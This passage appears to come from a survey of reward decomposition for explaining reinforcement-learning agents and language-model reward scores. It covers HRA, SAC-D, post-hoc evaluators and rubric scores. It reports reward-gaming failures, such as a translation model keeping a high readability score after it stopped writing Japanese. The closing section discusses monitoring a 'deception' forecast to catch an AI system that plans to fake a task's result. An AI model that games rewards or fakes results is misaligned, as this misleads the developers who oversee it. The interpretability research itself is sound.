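Separate values have also helped designers find faults. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent with HRA, in which each evaluator calculates values as if the agent will next take that evaluator's own best action. In a small grid world, the agent reached the square below a treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would end the episode, but the separate values showed that the evaluators predicted both the treasure and some gold after a bump into the wall. The two predictions depended on different routes, like those of the animal that waited for a fork in the path.

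Another agent had learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely. Near the landing pad, its decision to fire the main engine depended mostly on rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad. These were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The penalty for crashing hardly affected the decision, even though the designers wanted the agent to avoid crashes.

MacGlashan and colleagues extended the approach to soft actor-critic, a method for actions that vary continuously, such as engine thrust. The method gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. Their version, SAC-D, has a critic with one output for each reward and another for the bonus, and trains the actor on the weighted sum.

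Soft actor-critic normally keeps two copies of the critic and uses the lower estimate, to avoid overestimating values. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately would be too pessimistic. Suppose one copy predicts 6 for food and −3 for danger, and the other predicts 4 and −1. Both totals are 3, but the lower estimates, 4 and −3, add up to 1. SAC-D therefore takes all its predictions from the copy with the lower total.

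With continuous actions, there is no short list of alternatives to subtract. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a component's influence, or how much the next improvement to the action would change without it:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖.

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇ₐ gives the direction in which a small change to the action raises the value fastest, and λ is the step size. Since the total is a weighted sum, the difference between the two gradients is wᵢ∇ₐQᵢ. A component worth 100 whatever the agent does has no influence, while one worth 2 may have a lot if its value changes quickly with the action. The measure leaves out direction, so if food attracts an animal to the bush as strongly as danger repels it, each has half the total influence.

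In a spacecraft task like the one above, the shaping rewards again had a large influence throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues also found three specific problems:

- The spacecraft agent's predictions of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before paying the reward, and nothing the agent observed changed in the meantime. Its predictions improved when the researchers added an input for how long it had been still.
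- The agent sometimes predicted positive values for crashing, although a crash could only bring a penalty. Forcing these predictions to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's performance.
- A two-legged robot stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, so the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. The robot then made more progress early on.

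The robot case is the best evidence that the values had revealed a cause, because the researchers changed the suspected component and the behavior changed too. In the other two cases, correcting the fault mainly improved the predictions. The standard version of SAC-D eventually learned good policies for both tasks anyway, so the separate values made problems easier to find but weren't essential for success.

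### When is the explanation true?

A chart with a tall bar for food suggests that the animal went to the bush because it would find food there. This is true only if the evaluator labeled "food" tracks food, its prediction was accurate, and that prediction affected the choice.

An inaccurate prediction can still explain a choice. The animal that waited for the fork did so because it wrongly expected both food and water. But a user who read the chart as a forecast would make the same mistake. Septon et al. and Amitai et al. both built their agents on HRA, which makes this kind of mistake. Their participants could use the bars to identify an agent's priorities, but the bars may not have shown what the agent would get.

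Learning from the actions the agent takes doesn't always solve this problem. The agent in the strategy game learned with a form of Sarsa while taking some actions at random, including attacks on friendly forts. After training it no longer acted at random, but its values still included the expected losses from such attacks. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed that its values were too pessimistic, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid both problems by having every evaluator assume that the agent will take the action with the highest total. They prove that, with a table of values and enough experience of every action, each evaluator converges to the correct prediction for the best overall policy.

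Labels can mislead even when the predictions are accurate, because an evaluator learns to predict only what its reward measures. If the danger reward counts only bites, an evaluator may correctly predict zero danger for a bush with poisonous berries, and a user who reads "danger: 0" would think the bush was safe.

The third condition is the hardest to check when a separate actor picks the actions, as in soft actor-critic. The critic helped train the actor, but the actor doesn't use the critic when choosing an action. Suppose an animal's actor has learned to go to the bush when the animal is hungry. If the animal becomes thirsty and still goes to the bush out of habit, its values don't explain the choice, because they are higher for the stream. When it is hungry, the values and the habit both favor the bush, so a chart can't show whether the values affected that trip.

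A developer can test whether the separate values explain an action by changing a weight or hiding a component and checking whether the action changes. If the agent compares values each time it acts, removing the food value from the total should send the hungry animal to the stream, but if a trained actor picks the action on its own, the action won't change at first. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the connection between values and decisions is even weaker if the actor learns from the returns it receives rather than from the critic's predictions.

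### Critics trained afterwards

A critic of separate values can argue that none of this requires the agent to use them. A developer could train an agent on a single reward, fix its policy and then train separate evaluators to predict the policy's results. Those predictions don't require a total, so the evaluators can be as accurate as if they were part of the agent. With exact predictions and the same weights, they would produce the same bars. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentions that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had extra prediction outputs used mostly for diagnosis.

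This approach doesn't interfere with the agent's training, and it lets the developer add evaluators for outcomes the agent was never rewarded for, such as noise that bothers the neighbors. But the developer must be able to measure each outcome, and needs data on the actions the agent rejects as well as those it chooses. If the hungry animal never goes to the stream, its ordinary behavior provides no data on what would happen there.

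Evaluators trained afterwards are enough for a user who wants to know what will happen. But they may not show why an agent made a choice if its own predictions were wrong. If the animal that waited for the fork always turns left there, new evaluators will correctly predict one unit of food and no water from waiting. The animal could get more than that in the marsh, so only its own, mistaken predictions explain why it waited.

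Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, in general, a finished agent's values aren't enough to recover the outcomes it intended. In their example, an agent can go up or down, and either way the best next action earns 2. The value of the starting position is 2 in both cases, so nobody can tell from that number which route the agent expected to take. Their proof doesn't rule out training new evaluators on fresh experience, but those would learn what the agent does rather than what it expected.

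As a remedy, Yau and colleagues keep a record of what the agent expects to happen. Each time the agent updates an action value, they make a matching update to H, the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each state-action pair. Multiplying these visits by their rewards and adding them up gives exactly the agent's current action value, provided that H and the action values start at zero and the agent stores them in tables. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, though the method still worked well with them in experiments. In blackjack, the record showed that one agent stopped taking cards too early because it had learned from a small, fixed set of past games and overestimated its chance of going bust. Simulating future games would have shown the true odds instead of the agent's estimate.

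An agent that uses a single value to make decisions can still leave evidence of what it expected, if the designer collects that evidence during training. Lin and colleagues build predictions into the agent's action values because they consider it important for a sound explanation that the agent uses those predictions to form its preferences. A developer can then also test the explanation by changing a prediction or its weight, whereas changing an evaluator trained afterwards alters the explanation but not the agent's behavior.

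### Scores for language models

Some developers of language models use a reward model with a separate score for each attribute, as in the 2025 paper *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. Another option is a rubric, which awards points for each criterion on a list. Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for plain language. One answer gives the right diagnosis in plain language but doesn't say when to see a doctor, so it scores 6. Another says when to see a doctor in plain language but lacks the right diagnosis, so it scores 4. Subtracting the second answer's points from the first's on each criterion gives +5 for the diagnosis and −3 for the missing advice, so the diagnosis is a sufficient reason for the first answer's higher score.

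However, the model may not learn from these raw scores. GDPO, the 2026 method, rescales each reward separately, so a tiny raw difference on one attribute can cancel a large one on another. A developer therefore needs the rescaled scores to explain the training signal.

Attribute scores can also mislead when their labels don't match what they measure. The translation model that Ichihara and colleagues trained in 2025 could score highly for readability after it had stopped writing Japanese. A developer who saw that score next to the text would know which reward had gone wrong. Anyone who read the text could see that there was a problem, but with only a single total they might not know which reward had caused it.

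These scores show how a grader rated an answer during training. They don't show why a deployed model gives an answer, because the model normally chooses its words without computing the scores. A developer can run the reward model on the finished answer, but any model that wrote the same text would get the same score, even one trained without that reward. To find out whether the safety reward made a model more cautious, a developer could train a second model without it and compare the two models' answers. This takes much more work than reading a chart, and it explains a general tendency rather than why the model gave a particular answer.

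Separate scores can explain part of a deployed system's choice if the system uses them to choose. Suppose a model writes ten answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest total score. The separate scores explain why the system selected that answer over the other nine, but not why the model wrote those ten.

### Thousands of labels

Byrnes suggested in a comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues that an agent's list of values could have thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary, or even millions. The extra outputs might be practical, since connecting 10,000 outputs to a last hidden layer of 1,000 units takes about ten million connections, a small addition to a network with billions.

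People would have more trouble reading a longer list of values. Some participants in the strategy game struggled with six reward bars and a set of saliency maps. A minimal sufficient explanation would help only if a few components dominated, but many words overlap in meaning, so an advantage could be spread across several of them. If the bush's advantage of 6 in food were split equally among "food", "fruit", "berry" and "meal", each would count for 1.5, and the explanation would need three of them to outweigh disadvantages totaling 3. A developer could group related words, but would then be back to a shorter list.

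Each component also needs something to learn from. An animal's body can register food, but no sensor measures "betrayal" or "loyalty". Another AI system could label the agent's experience, but the evaluator would then learn to predict those labels, including any mistakes.

A designer is unlikely to have a separate reward for each word, so most of the words would probably have no weight in the total. Their values would be forecasts, and they wouldn't explain the agent's choices any better than evaluators trained afterwards. But even with no weight, a forecast for "deception", for example, might distinguish an AI system's plan to do a task from a plan to fake the result. The component for the task reward would be high in both cases if the system expected to get the reward either way.

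Software could watch for such warnings, so nobody would have to read the whole list. But if each of 10,000 forecasts had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm at each decision, the software would report ten on average every time. Developers would probably have to choose a few labels to monitor and test those carefully. Smith and colleagues themselves doubt that more objectives would make an agent easier to predict, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.
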